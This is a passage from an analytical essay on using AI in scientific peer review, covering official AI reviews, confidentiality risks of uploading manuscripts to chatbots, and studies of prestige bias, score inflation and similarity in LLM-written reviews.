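The size of this effect is unclear. A randomized comparison at ICML 2026 found almost no difference in scores or decisions between a ban on AI and limited use, which is evidence against a large average effect. But some reviewers under the ban used models anyway, and summaries could have pushed individual reviewers in opposite directions without changing the average much.

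A model's answer to a narrow question is easier to check. A reviewer who asks why one line of a proof follows from the line before can check the answer against the page. Checking a summary of the whole paper requires reading the whole paper, which is a good reason for the astronomers' requirement that referees do so. It probably also helps if reviewers form a view before consulting the model, because they then have something to compare its account with.

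Error-checking has a similar weakness. A reviewer can quickly confirm an error that a model flags, but confirming that there are no errors takes the full check that the model was meant to save. So only the flagged errors meet the usual test of whether a human can verify the output quickly. Reviewers could reasonably act on flagged errors and ignore reports that there are none, but a tired reviewer will be tempted to trust those reports too.

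### The case for official AI reviews

AAAI ran the largest test so far. For its 2026 conference, it gave each of the 22,977 papers sent to full review one labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, alongside the human reviews. Fichtl and colleagues found one medical journal with its own program, *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, and Lu and colleagues report that NeurIPS 2026 supplied LLM output to its review process.

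One argument for using AI in peer review is scale. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), in *Management Science*, cites evidence that LLMs raise researchers' output of papers by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. The supply of human reviewers will not grow at that rate, but a conference can buy more computing time.

Speed is a weaker reason. A model can draft a review in minutes, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues caution that nobody had tested whether this shortens the time to a decision. If the AI review is added to the human reviews, the editor still has to wait for the slowest human. AI would save time only by replacing a reviewer or by helping editors reject some papers early.

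Official reviews could also make access more equal. Harvard's rapidPeer service pays experts to review faculty members' drafts before journal submission, and only a few other institutions have joined it. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that AI reviews beat rapidPeer's in blind comparisons. If that holds up, a journal could offer every author the kind of feedback that now goes mainly to people at rich universities. The same model would also review every submission, whereas today the AI tools used, if any, depend on the reviewers.

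The strongest reason for official AI reviews may be that one system is easier to inspect than thousands of private chats. The journal chooses the model, instructions and data terms, and it can keep records and test for bias. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, by Lu and colleagues, summarizes the proposal that journals use models in a structured front-line review, which people oversee and authors can contest, instead of leaving referees to use them privately. Labels also help with correlated error. If three reviewers privately consult the same chatbot, the editor may take their agreement for confirmation, but an editor who sees one labelled AI report can discount it. This benefit depends on reviewers not consulting chatbots themselves, which an official review doesn't prevent.

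### What its advocates concede

King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better revised papers, or what would happen if a whole field switched to them, and they expect "concerning downsides" as well as benefits. Lu and colleagues, who favor journal-run technical checks, warn that authors will start writing for the model, just as companies changed their financial disclosures once they knew machines read them. A single official model makes this easier because authors have only one model to write for. Publishing its instructions would let outsiders audit it, but would also let authors test their drafts against it.

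Official AI reviews also create work for the people who read them. When Fichtl and colleagues generated reviews of 50 ICLR submissions, GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human reviews. A newer model with better instructions could write shorter reviews, but someone would still have to sort the important objections from the rest.

The evidence is better for adding one AI review than for replacing several human ones. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours scoring 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no similar human counterpart, so an AI review can add something. But two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers, so a second or third AI reviewer would add less. A new journal, the *Generative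 Economic Review*, nonetheless has three AI reviewers assess each paper and one human editor decide, according to its mission statement, *Generative Knowledge* (2026).

A more moderate version would still have humans judge significance, but fewer of them. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) asks whether a journal would need any other reviewers if a machine handled verification and one expert judged significance and watched for the machine's biases.

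The 2014 NeurIPS experiment suggests that it would. Take the variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for shared quality (1.28) and private opinion (1.27), and leave harshness aside. With *n* reviewers, the share of variance in the average score that reflects shared quality is

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/*n*).

That is 75% with three reviewers and 50% with one. If the private opinions were mostly about significance, a model that checked every proof would not make up the difference. If they came partly from reviewers noticing different errors, a good checker would remove some of the noise and reduce the loss.

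## Whether using an LLM breaches confidentiality

Supporters of a ban are right that a reviewer who uploads a manuscript without permission breaks the promise of confidentiality, even if nobody is harmed. Authors could lose credit for an idea or the right to patent it, and patients could lose their privacy, but only if the text gets from the company's servers to people who can use it.

Whether uploading a manuscript to an LLM breaches confidentiality depends on permission, so the same upload can be a breach at an Elsevier journal and acceptable under ICML's permissive policy. Where a journal has no rule, reviewers should probably assume that an invitation to review is not permission to share the manuscript. The harm from an upload depends on what the LLM company does with the text, which varies widely by account type.

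### Storage

When a reviewer attaches a submission to a chatbot and asks why the main theorem holds, software on the company's servers extracts the text and passes it to the model with the question. The company saves the conversation so that the reviewer can return to it. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers "in the US and around the world", so the reviewer will seldom know which country the manuscript is in.

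The retention periods below are for chats from personal accounts and come from OpenAI's help pages, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Personal account | Usual storage | Reasons for keeping text longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | OpenAI has already separated the text from the account, or needs it for security or legal reasons |
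| Claude | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, up to 2 years if an automated system flags the chat as a violation, 5 years for feedback |
| Gemini | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the "Keep Activity" setting off | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read the chat, even if the user deletes it |

A reviewer can easily trigger the longer retention periods by accident. Even with Keep Activity off, if they send feedback on a helpful answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files, and may keep them for up to three years. A manuscript about malware or a dangerous pathogen might also set off an automated misuse filter.

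Business contracts shorten the time that text is stored. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes text sent through its API, the interface that programmers use, within 30 days, with exceptions for misuse and the law. Some customers can get "zero data retention", under which Anthropic stores their text only to comply with the law or combat misuse. But Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes Claude Teams and Claude Enterprise from zero retention, apart from the coding tool Claude Code, so a reviewer with a university subscription can't assume that it applies.

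The terms also change. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required data retention for its most capable models, so customers with zero retention had to turn storage on to use them. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company backed away from this requirement in September after businesses objected. A reviewer who checked the terms in May would have had to check them again in June and September.

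### Staff who read chats

Company staff and contractors do read some chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. They don't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows earlier uses and where the person may live. In a small field, that might be enough to guess who the reviewer is.

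OpenAI first runs a filter that removes personal information, and it admits that the filter makes mistakes. The filter wouldn't protect most manuscripts, because an unpublished proof or trial result isn't personal information and would stay in the text.

Opting out of training removes only some of this access. OpenAI's staff and service providers may still read chats to investigate abuse, answer support requests or handle legal matters. Google uses human reviewers to protect its services even when Keep Activity is off. According to Constantin, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models only for users who have turned on the setting that allows it. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about human review, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

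The chance that a contractor is a competitor of the authors is tiny, and OpenAI's service providers have confidentiality obligations. But OpenAI and Google both tell users not to enter sensitive or confidential material that they wouldn't want someone reviewing their chats to see. That warning covers an unpublished manuscript.

### Training and memorization

Companies may also train later models on chats from personal accounts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists users' interactions with ChatGPT among the training sources for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although public web pages made up the vast majority of the training data.

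During training, a model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. One pass over a manuscript changes these numbers very little, and training on billions of other texts shifts them in other directions. If the same passage appears thousands of times, the small changes add up until the model can reproduce it, which researchers call memorization.

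Reciting a passage takes near-certainty at every step. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the chance that it writes 50 correct tokens in a row, or roughly 35 words, is

*p*^50.

That is about 61% when *p* is 0.99, but only 0.5% when *p* is 0.9. For most of an unfamiliar paper, *p* would be well below 0.9.

Models do recite some texts. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had to add a filter to block regurgitation of protected books and news articles. But popular books and articles appear on the web in many copies, while a reviewer's upload may appear in the training data only once. Larger models memorize more, and models recite more when the prompt contains a long piece of the original, which a stranger wouldn't have. Still, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could reproduce some strings that occurred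 in only one training document, though usually many times within it. A name coined in a paper and repeated throughout it would resemble those strings more than the rest of the text would.

A leaked idea is harder to rule out. When contractors rate replies, the company can train the model to produce replies like the ones they prefer, so the model may learn more from its own summary of a manuscript than from the manuscript itself. The summary contains the idea without the authors' wording, and a later model could reword it again. Companies usually collect training data months before they release a model, which gives some protection because many papers are public by then. Papers that are rejected several times are exposed the longest.

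A model is very unlikely to reproduce the text of a manuscript that appeared only once in its training data. The exact probability depends on how many chats the companies train on and how they select them, which they mostly don't disclose.

Reviewers can reduce the risk further by opting out of model training before they upload anything. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out covers only new conversations. Anthropic excludes earlier chats from future training once a user turns the training setting off, but it can't remove them from training runs in progress or finished models. Both companies exclude business and API customers' text from training by default, although customers can choose to share it.

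### Legal demands

Deleting a chat doesn't always delete the text. In 2025, after The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero retention, but not Enterprise or Edu, the versions for large organizations and universities. The obligation ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still keeps some data from April to September of that year in secure storage. It may therefore still have a copy of a submission that a reviewer uploaded on a personal plan that summer, even if the reviewer soon deleted it.

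The publishers also asked to see chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business, university and API customers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the magistrate judge rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for the conversations that involved the publishers. A district judge upheld her order in January 2026. He found that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs as well.

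Many reviewers were already using ChatGPT during the sampled period, so at least one of the 20 million conversations probably contains part of a manuscript. The lawyers reading them are looking for copied news articles, so the manuscript's authors have little to fear. Still, after the upload, neither they nor the reviewer could have kept the text from the lawyers.

### Accidental exposure

Text entered into an LLM can also leak by accident. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and a chat's title often names its subject. In 2025 search engines listed conversations that users had shared through public links, and OpenAI withdrew the feature that allowed this. Google warns that Gemini, when acting for a user, can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly", and that people who build small apps inside Gemini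 can see whatever others enter into them. A business contract doesn't prevent bugs, but zero retention means less stored text for a bug to expose.

### Would anyone notice a leak?

The usual examples of a leak through a reviewer's LLM are hypothetical, like the two imaginary reviewers that Lauer and colleagues described for NIH. In 2023, Hosseini and Horbach supported banning reviewers from using LLMs on grant applications. They wrote that AI use "might give away novel ideas and solutions" but did not describe a case where it had.

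A lack of reported leaks would be weak evidence that leaks don't happen. Authors rarely know who reviewed their paper or what software the reviewer used. If a chatbot later suggests their idea to a rival group, neither group can trace its source, and two groups often have the same idea independently. The authors may also have uploaded a draft themselves to improve the English. A reviewer who noticed a leak couldn't report it without admitting to causing it.

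The lack of cases is some evidence that chatbots don't often recite unpublished papers word for word, since some authors would probably have recognized their own sentences. It is almost no evidence about whether chatbots paraphrase unpublished ideas. The risk is also worth comparing with the one authors already take with human reviewers, who could steal an idea without any software.

A more specific concern is that uploading a manuscript to an LLM could put a patent at risk. In many countries, an inventor who publicly discloses an invention before filing can lose the right to patent it, though US law allows a one-year grace period. Uploading the text is probably not a public disclosure if only the company's systems and a few staff can see it, but sharing the chat through a public link could be.

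### Three manuscripts

#### A clinical paper with patient details

A case report about someone with a rare disease may give the patient's age, hospital and treatment dates. The patient agreed to publication in a journal, but probably not to any other use. Removing the patient's name does little to hide their identity when only a few people have the condition, and OpenAI says its filter can miss uncommon identifiers. Raw data that reviewers receive with a paper may reveal more than the text.

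European law may be stricter than reviewers expect. Constantin describes *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an organization's duty to inform people about a transfer of their data depends on what the organization itself knows, even if the recipient couldn't identify anyone. It is unclear who would owe that duty when a reviewer uploads a paper, but the AI company's inability to identify the patient would be a poor defense. The authors' consent can't solve this, because the privacy at stake is the patient's. For a paper with patient data, a ban on uploading to outside companies seems clearly right to me, even if a leak is unlikely.

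#### A paper already public as a preprint

A preprint is a version of a paper that the authors post online, often before or during review. Uploading this public version to an LLM can't reveal the research, and an AI company may already have collected it from the web. The authors' choice of journal and anything they added since posting are still confidential. A reviewer can protect both by using the posted version and leaving out the journal's name and the review form. In a double-blind review, though, searching for the preprint would reveal the authors' names to the reviewer.

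PREreview, a platform where people review preprints, tells its reviewers never to feed an entire preprint to a model and ask for a review. Sansing (2026) explains in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the AI company might train on the text without the author's consent or any recognition. That is a reasonable complaint about how AI companies treat authors, but it isn't a breach of confidentiality, since it would apply equally to any other public paper.

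#### A paper sent to a model that the journal hosts

Authors already trust a journal with their manuscript, and the journal passes it to editors, reviewers and whoever runs its submission system. A model the journal contracts for is one more recipient, chosen by the journal that promised confidentiality. For example, in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues compared human and LLM reviews in a private workspace that the BMJ Group, a medical publisher, has on Google's cloud. Hoch defends in-house tools at PLOS on the same grounds.

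The journal can still break its promise of confidentiality if it doesn't tell authors, or if its contract lets the company reuse the text. A hosted tool also puts thousands of unpublished manuscripts in one place, so a single failure would be more serious than one reviewer's careless upload. But a journal can negotiate the company's terms, which a single reviewer has little power to do.

### Comparing the remedies

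ICML's permissive policy, reproduced by Kim and colleagues, called tools "privacy-compliant" if they met its limits on training and storage. It applied the term to institutional subscriptions, self-hosted models and personal subscriptions with an explicit opt-out from training. The organizers added, "We understand that this is an oversimplification."

The definition is weakest on personal subscriptions. Opting out stops training, but staff may still read chats for other reasons, and the court's order covered paid personal plans. A ChatGPT chat that the reviewer never deletes has no obvious retention limit, because the 30-day limit starts only at deletion. The definition protects best against training on the manuscript, which is one of the less likely ways for a single paper to leak. Its practical advantage is that a reviewer can follow it in a minute.

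Elsevier's test for a private tool is stricter because the tool must also not share text with third parties. In its guide *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, Elsevier tells reviewers to check even tools their institution has approved. But Elsevier also bars reviewers from putting manuscripts into private tools, so the test protects only the confidential information in a reviewer's own draft.

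| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out on a personal account | Training on new chats, and staff review to improve models | Storage, other staff access and court orders |
| Business contract | Training by default, often some of the storage | Exceptions for misuse and the law |
| Zero retention | Most stored text, and so most of what a court or a bug could expose | Exceptions for misuse and the law, and limits on which products qualify |
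| Local model | The outside company | The security of the machine, and the need for permission |
| Journal-hosted model | The reviewer's choice of company | Trust in the journal and its supplier |
| Author consent | The breach of the promise to authors | The physical risks, and the rights of patients |

A local model gives the most protection, provided the reviewer doesn't let it search the web, because the search terms can reveal the paper's subject. It is also the least convenient remedy, since the most capable downloadable models need far more memory than a laptop has and most reviewers would depend on their institution to run one. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) surveyed 120 software engineering researchers and found that only six used local models for reviewing. Journal-hosted tools look more practical, because one contract can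 cover every reviewer and authors can learn the terms before they submit. Consent works best alongside such a tool. If a journal demands consent to any chatbot as a condition of submission, authors who need the publication can hardly refuse.

### What would settle the question

An experiment could measure how often models memorize text that is uploaded once. Researchers could write 1,000 fake manuscripts, put an invented sentence in each, and upload each manuscript once to a personal account with training switched on. When the company released its next models, the researchers would type the start of each sentence and see whether the model finished it. They would also test invented sentences they had never uploaded, to allow for lucky guesses. If the model finished none of the 1,000 uploaded sentences, the true rate would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb 3/*n*.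 The researchers could also plant a made-up finding in each manuscript and ask about it in different wording, to test for leaked ideas.

The result would be more informative if the company revealed how many of the 1,000 chats it had trained on. An independent audit of access logs could show how often staff open chats that contain unpublished papers. OpenAI says it logs all access to user content, so the records for such an audit should exist.

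Neither test would show whether reviewers have permission to use an LLM. A journal can settle that by naming the tools reviewers may use for manuscripts and telling authors about them before they submit.

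## Whether AI reviewers are biased, and whether humans are worse

An AI tool can give unfair reviews even if the journal has approved it and told authors about it. Researchers have mainly tested whether LLMs favour well-known authors and institutions, inflate scores, or favour LLM-written text. Human reviewers are biased too, so a model's bias is a reason not to use it only if it makes decisions less fair than they are now.

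### Testing for bias by changing one detail

Papers from famous universities tend to score better, but they may also be better papers. To separate the effect of prestige from that of quality, researchers give a reviewer the same paper several times and change only the author's name or university. Economists had already tested employers this way, by changing the names on CVs. The method suits LLMs even better, because a human would recognize the second copy, but a model that receives each copy in a separate request has no memory of the last one.

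Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this in *Prestige over merit*, where they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, assess ten articles from the journal *PNAS* as if they were unpublished. Each article carried one of 40 invented author names and one of four real universities, which were Harvard, Stanford, and a much less prestigious public university in each of their states. The model answered five questions per paper, and they repeated each combination 50 times. Including a few runs without names, they collected 402,500 answers.

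The differences were small. Affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered the quality score by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It also raised the share of rejection recommendations from 6.7% to 7.2%. Gender and race changed quality scores by 0.3% or less on average, but women did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. All ten articles had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. An author's name or university could matter more for a borderline paper.

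### Known authors and institutions

In 2024 Ye and colleagues reported in *Are We There Yet?* that LLMs favoured well-known authors when they could see the names, and most newer models still do. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, had five models rate 600 ICLR 2026 submissions, once with no author line and once with each of three author descriptions, which ranged from "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" to a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same submission higher with the most flattering description than with the least, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10. The rise was 0.5 for Claude Opus 5. The average rise across all five models is less certain, because the paper gives it as 0.32 in one comparison and 0.18 in another that appears to use the same prompt and text.

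*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no such effect in two older models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large. Qwen's average score was 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with invented, modest-sounding ones. But both models gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 8.1, including papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. A model that barely responds to quality may not respond to names either, so these results are weak evidence about more discerning models.

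An average near zero can also hide biases in opposite directions. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three current models rate the writing in four of his own texts and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". On average across the four texts, Gemini 4 Argon scored the "Chen" version only 0.05 points lower out of 10, but it scored that version 0.24 points higher for an exam answer and 0.35 points lower for an extract from a popular book. Popov's texts weren't research papers and he asked only about writing quality, but an audit of AI reviewers that reported only averages would miss the same pattern.

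Human reviewers also respond to names. Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* describes an experiment with a mock manuscript at an orthopaedic journal. Reviewers recommended publication more often when the manuscript listed distinguished authors than when it listed none. ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) examined 5,027 submissions and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after the change.

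Some evidence on human reviewers looks more reassuring. *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers, social bias* reports no bias by gender, language or institutional prestige in three sets of reviews, and only weak signs of regional bias. But the analysis defined bias as an interaction between the author's attributes and the reviewer's, so it can show whether reviewers favour people like themselves but not whether they all share a preference for famous universities.

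Two comparisons of models with humans reached opposite results. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* reports that von Wedel and colleagues paired 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations and asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject each one. Acceptance rates differed by 1.7% between higher- and lower-ranked affiliations, compared with 12.5% in earlier reports on human reviewers. If current models kept that advantage over humans, using them in place of human reviewers who can see names would make review fairer. But GPT-3.5 is now very old, it was given abstracts rather than full papers, and the human figure comes from separate studies of different manuscripts.

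The models look worse than human reviewers in Zhao and colleagues' figures. They compared ICLR 2026 papers that were already online as preprints, whose authors a human reviewer could look up, with papers that were not. Human scores rose with the authors' institutional prestige in both groups, but over the whole range of prestige they rose 0.06 to 0.19 points more for the preprints. Zhao and colleagues call this an upper bound, since authors who post preprints tend to come from more prestigious institutions. The models' 0.2 to 0.6 is larger, but the prompt told the models how famous the author was, while human reviewers had to look this up, and many probably didn't.

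Nobody yet knows whether human reviewers or current models are more biased by prestige. Finding out would require giving both the same manuscripts with the same names attached. Howell and colleagues call for this kind of matched comparison.

A journal can remove authors' names without waiting for that comparison. Howell and colleagues argue that this works better for models than for people, because a model sees only the text it is given, which software can check for names. Removing names also works better than telling a model to be fair, which they say brings only superficial or unstable improvements. But it doesn't help when a reviewer pastes a manuscript that still has the names into a chatbot.

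Removing names may not be enough, though. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers, apparently because preprints or press coverage had appeared in its training data. Howell and colleagues had to reword the titles and abstracts to prevent this. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave LLMs only titles and abstracts and asked which of five experts had written each paper. The models narrowed down the authors more efficiently than humans did. Picking from five names is much easier than picking from a whole field, and a model that can guess an author when asked doesn't necessarily use the guess when it scores a paper. Human reviewers can often find the authors too. Of the ICLR 2026 papers that received a decision, 38% were online before review began.

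### Inflated scores

Early evidence suggested that LLMs were too generous. *The AI Review Lottery*, a 2024 study of reviews at ICLR, found that AI-assisted reviews scored a paper about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper, and raised its probability of acceptance by 3.1%. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which cites that study, tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers. The researchers told the model to scrutinize weaknesses and gave it a sample paper for each possible score, but it still overrated papers that humans had scored low.

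In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o write complete reviews. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. Human reviewers who used an LLM were also lenient towards weak papers, but much less so, which suggests that they corrected or ignored some of the LLM's output.

Newer models differ in how harshly they score papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared LLM and human scores for 100 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as talks, the higher honour. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rejected papers and posters about as humans did, but gave the talks lower scores than humans did. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave higher scores than humans in all three groups.

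| Model | Papers | Human scores | Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large (Alharbi) | 165 from ICLR 2026 | Averages from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances | Averages from 7.0 to 8.1 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Baumann and colleagues) | 60 from ICLR 2026 | Average 4.3 | Averages 7.3 and 6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez) | 300 from ICLR 2026 | Medians 4.0 (rejected), 5.3 (poster), 6.5 (talk) | Medians 4, 6, 6 |
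| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez) | The same 300 | The same | Medians 6, 8, 8 |
| Five models, including Claude Opus 5 (Zhao and colleagues) | 600 from ICLR 2026 | 2.7 for the weakest group, 6.4 for a strong one | 4.3 to 5.6, and 5.7 to 6.5 |

If every paper had an AI score, a conference could correct for inflation alone by subtracting a point from each score, and the ranking would stay the same. Compression is worse because it shrinks the differences that the ranking depends on. Zhao and colleagues' two groups of papers were 3.7 points apart in human scores but at most 2.2 points apart in any model's scores. Part of that narrowing is an artefact of noise in the human scores, since a new set of human reviewers would also have given the lowest-scoring papers somewhat better marks and the highest-scoring ones somewhat worse.

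Inflated AI scores also do harm when only some papers get them and the area chair doesn't know which. Human generosity varies too. Cortes and Lawrence estimated a variance of 0.24 for reviewers' general harshness in 2014, which means reviewers typically differed from the average by about 0.5 points. Getting a generous human reviewer therefore mattered more than the 0.14-point inflation in *The AI Review Lottery*, but it matters less than getting a model that gives every paper a 7.

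Human scores also predicted decisions better in Baumann and colleagues' study of 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. This difference probably overstates the gap in skill, because most of these papers will have had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging several scores removes noise. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews that looked machine-written.

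### LLM-written text

If LLMs favoured papers that LLMs helped write, authors who wrote their own papers would lose out. Sharma and colleagues looked for this bias in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated LLM use from word frequencies, a method that misses some use and wrongly flags some human writing.

At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference of 0.38 points at first looks like a bonus for LLM-written text, and it remained after adjusting for research area.

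But those averages compare different papers. Sharma and colleagues therefore took the 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind, and subtracted the human score from the LLM-assisted score within each paper. The gap was 0.34 for LLM-assisted papers and 0.24 for the others, so the bonus shrank to 0.10, which chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.058). Most of the original difference arose because LLM-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones, at 6.2% of the lowest-rated papers and 2.2% of the highest-rated.

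Human reviewers also scored weak LLM-assisted papers about a point lower than other weak papers, but they showed no such gap among strong papers. They may dislike the style, or the weak LLM-assisted papers may have worse faults that one reviewer's score doesn't capture.

Popov's second experiment found that a model can prefer its own company's writing and still mark down text that carries an AI label. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 90 short texts, and one model from each company scored all of them. After Popov adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each writer did overall, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own company's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 lower. When he changed only the filename, all three scored files with an LLM's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with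 a person's name.

This kind of self-preference would matter most in an official AI review, because one model would score every paper, including those it had polished.

### How similar AI reviews are

Bias towards particular authors is only part of the concern. Baumann and colleagues also wanted to know whether AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do. They turned each review into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, with an OpenAI embedding model. The similarity of two reviews *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

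sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. They averaged it in two ways:

- IntraSim is the average similarity between all pairs of reviews of the same paper. It shows how much a second review repeats the first.
- InterSim is the average similarity between reviews of different papers. It shows how far reviewers write the same thing whatever they read.

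They calculated InterSim for all 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, using a commercial AI-text detector's labels to separate fully AI-generated reviews from the rest. They also had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers and compared these reviews with the papers' real ones. The last column below is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

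| Comparison | Human reviews | AI reviews | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterSim, all ICLR 2026 reviews | 0.467 (includes AI-assisted reviews) | 0.486 | 0.29 |
| IntraSim, 60 papers | 0.811 | 0.882 | 1.47 |
| InterSim, 60 papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 | 1.41 |
| InterSim, 60 papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 | 3.55 |

The effect in real reviews is small. With *d* at 0.29, and assuming bell-shaped distributions, a random pair of AI-generated reviews is more similar than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. In the simulation, *d* is 1.47 and the figure is about 85%. The simulation exaggerates the effect because every AI review came from one fixed prompt and one of two models, while real reviewers choose their own models and prompts. Some of the similarity also comes from stock phrases. "How does the method handle"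 appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrase in the real reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. But the gap in similarity grew when Baumann and colleagues kept only the weaknesses and questions, so boilerplate in the summaries doesn't explain it.

Text similarity can't show whether two reviewers agree. Two reviews might use nearly the same words but disagree about whether the experiments are convincing, while two that share no phrases might rest on the same mistake. If a paper has one fatal flaw, good reviewers should all mention it, which makes their reviews more alike.

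*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, in which 45 scientists compared reviews, found that two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than two humans' did. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that LLMs more often criticized missing comparisons with existing methods, while humans more often criticized computing costs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, found that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS gave more space to summaries and less to originality. If several reviewers of one paper all rely on a model, they may all give too little attention to whether the work is new.

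### When errors cancel

Similar reviews matter because averaging removes only the errors that reviewers don't share. If each judge's error has variance *s*² and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*, the errors of *n* judges sum to a variance of *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*², and their average has variance

*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

For four judges:

- If *r* is 0.1, the variance is *s*² × 1.3 / 4 = 0.325*s*². The four are worth about three independent judges.
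- If *r* is 0.7, it is *s*² × 3.1 / 4 = 0.775*s*². The four are worth about 1.3 independent judges.

Baumann and colleagues think human reviewers are closer to the first case and models closer to the second. They point out that nobody can check this directly, because papers have no agreed true quality to measure errors against.

What they could measure was how far scores agree. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human scores. But 0.49 isn't *r*, because two good reviewers agree partly by seeing the same real quality. If real quality accounts for a share *q* of the variance in a judge's scores, and the scores correlate at *c*, then the errors correlate at

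*r* = (*c* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

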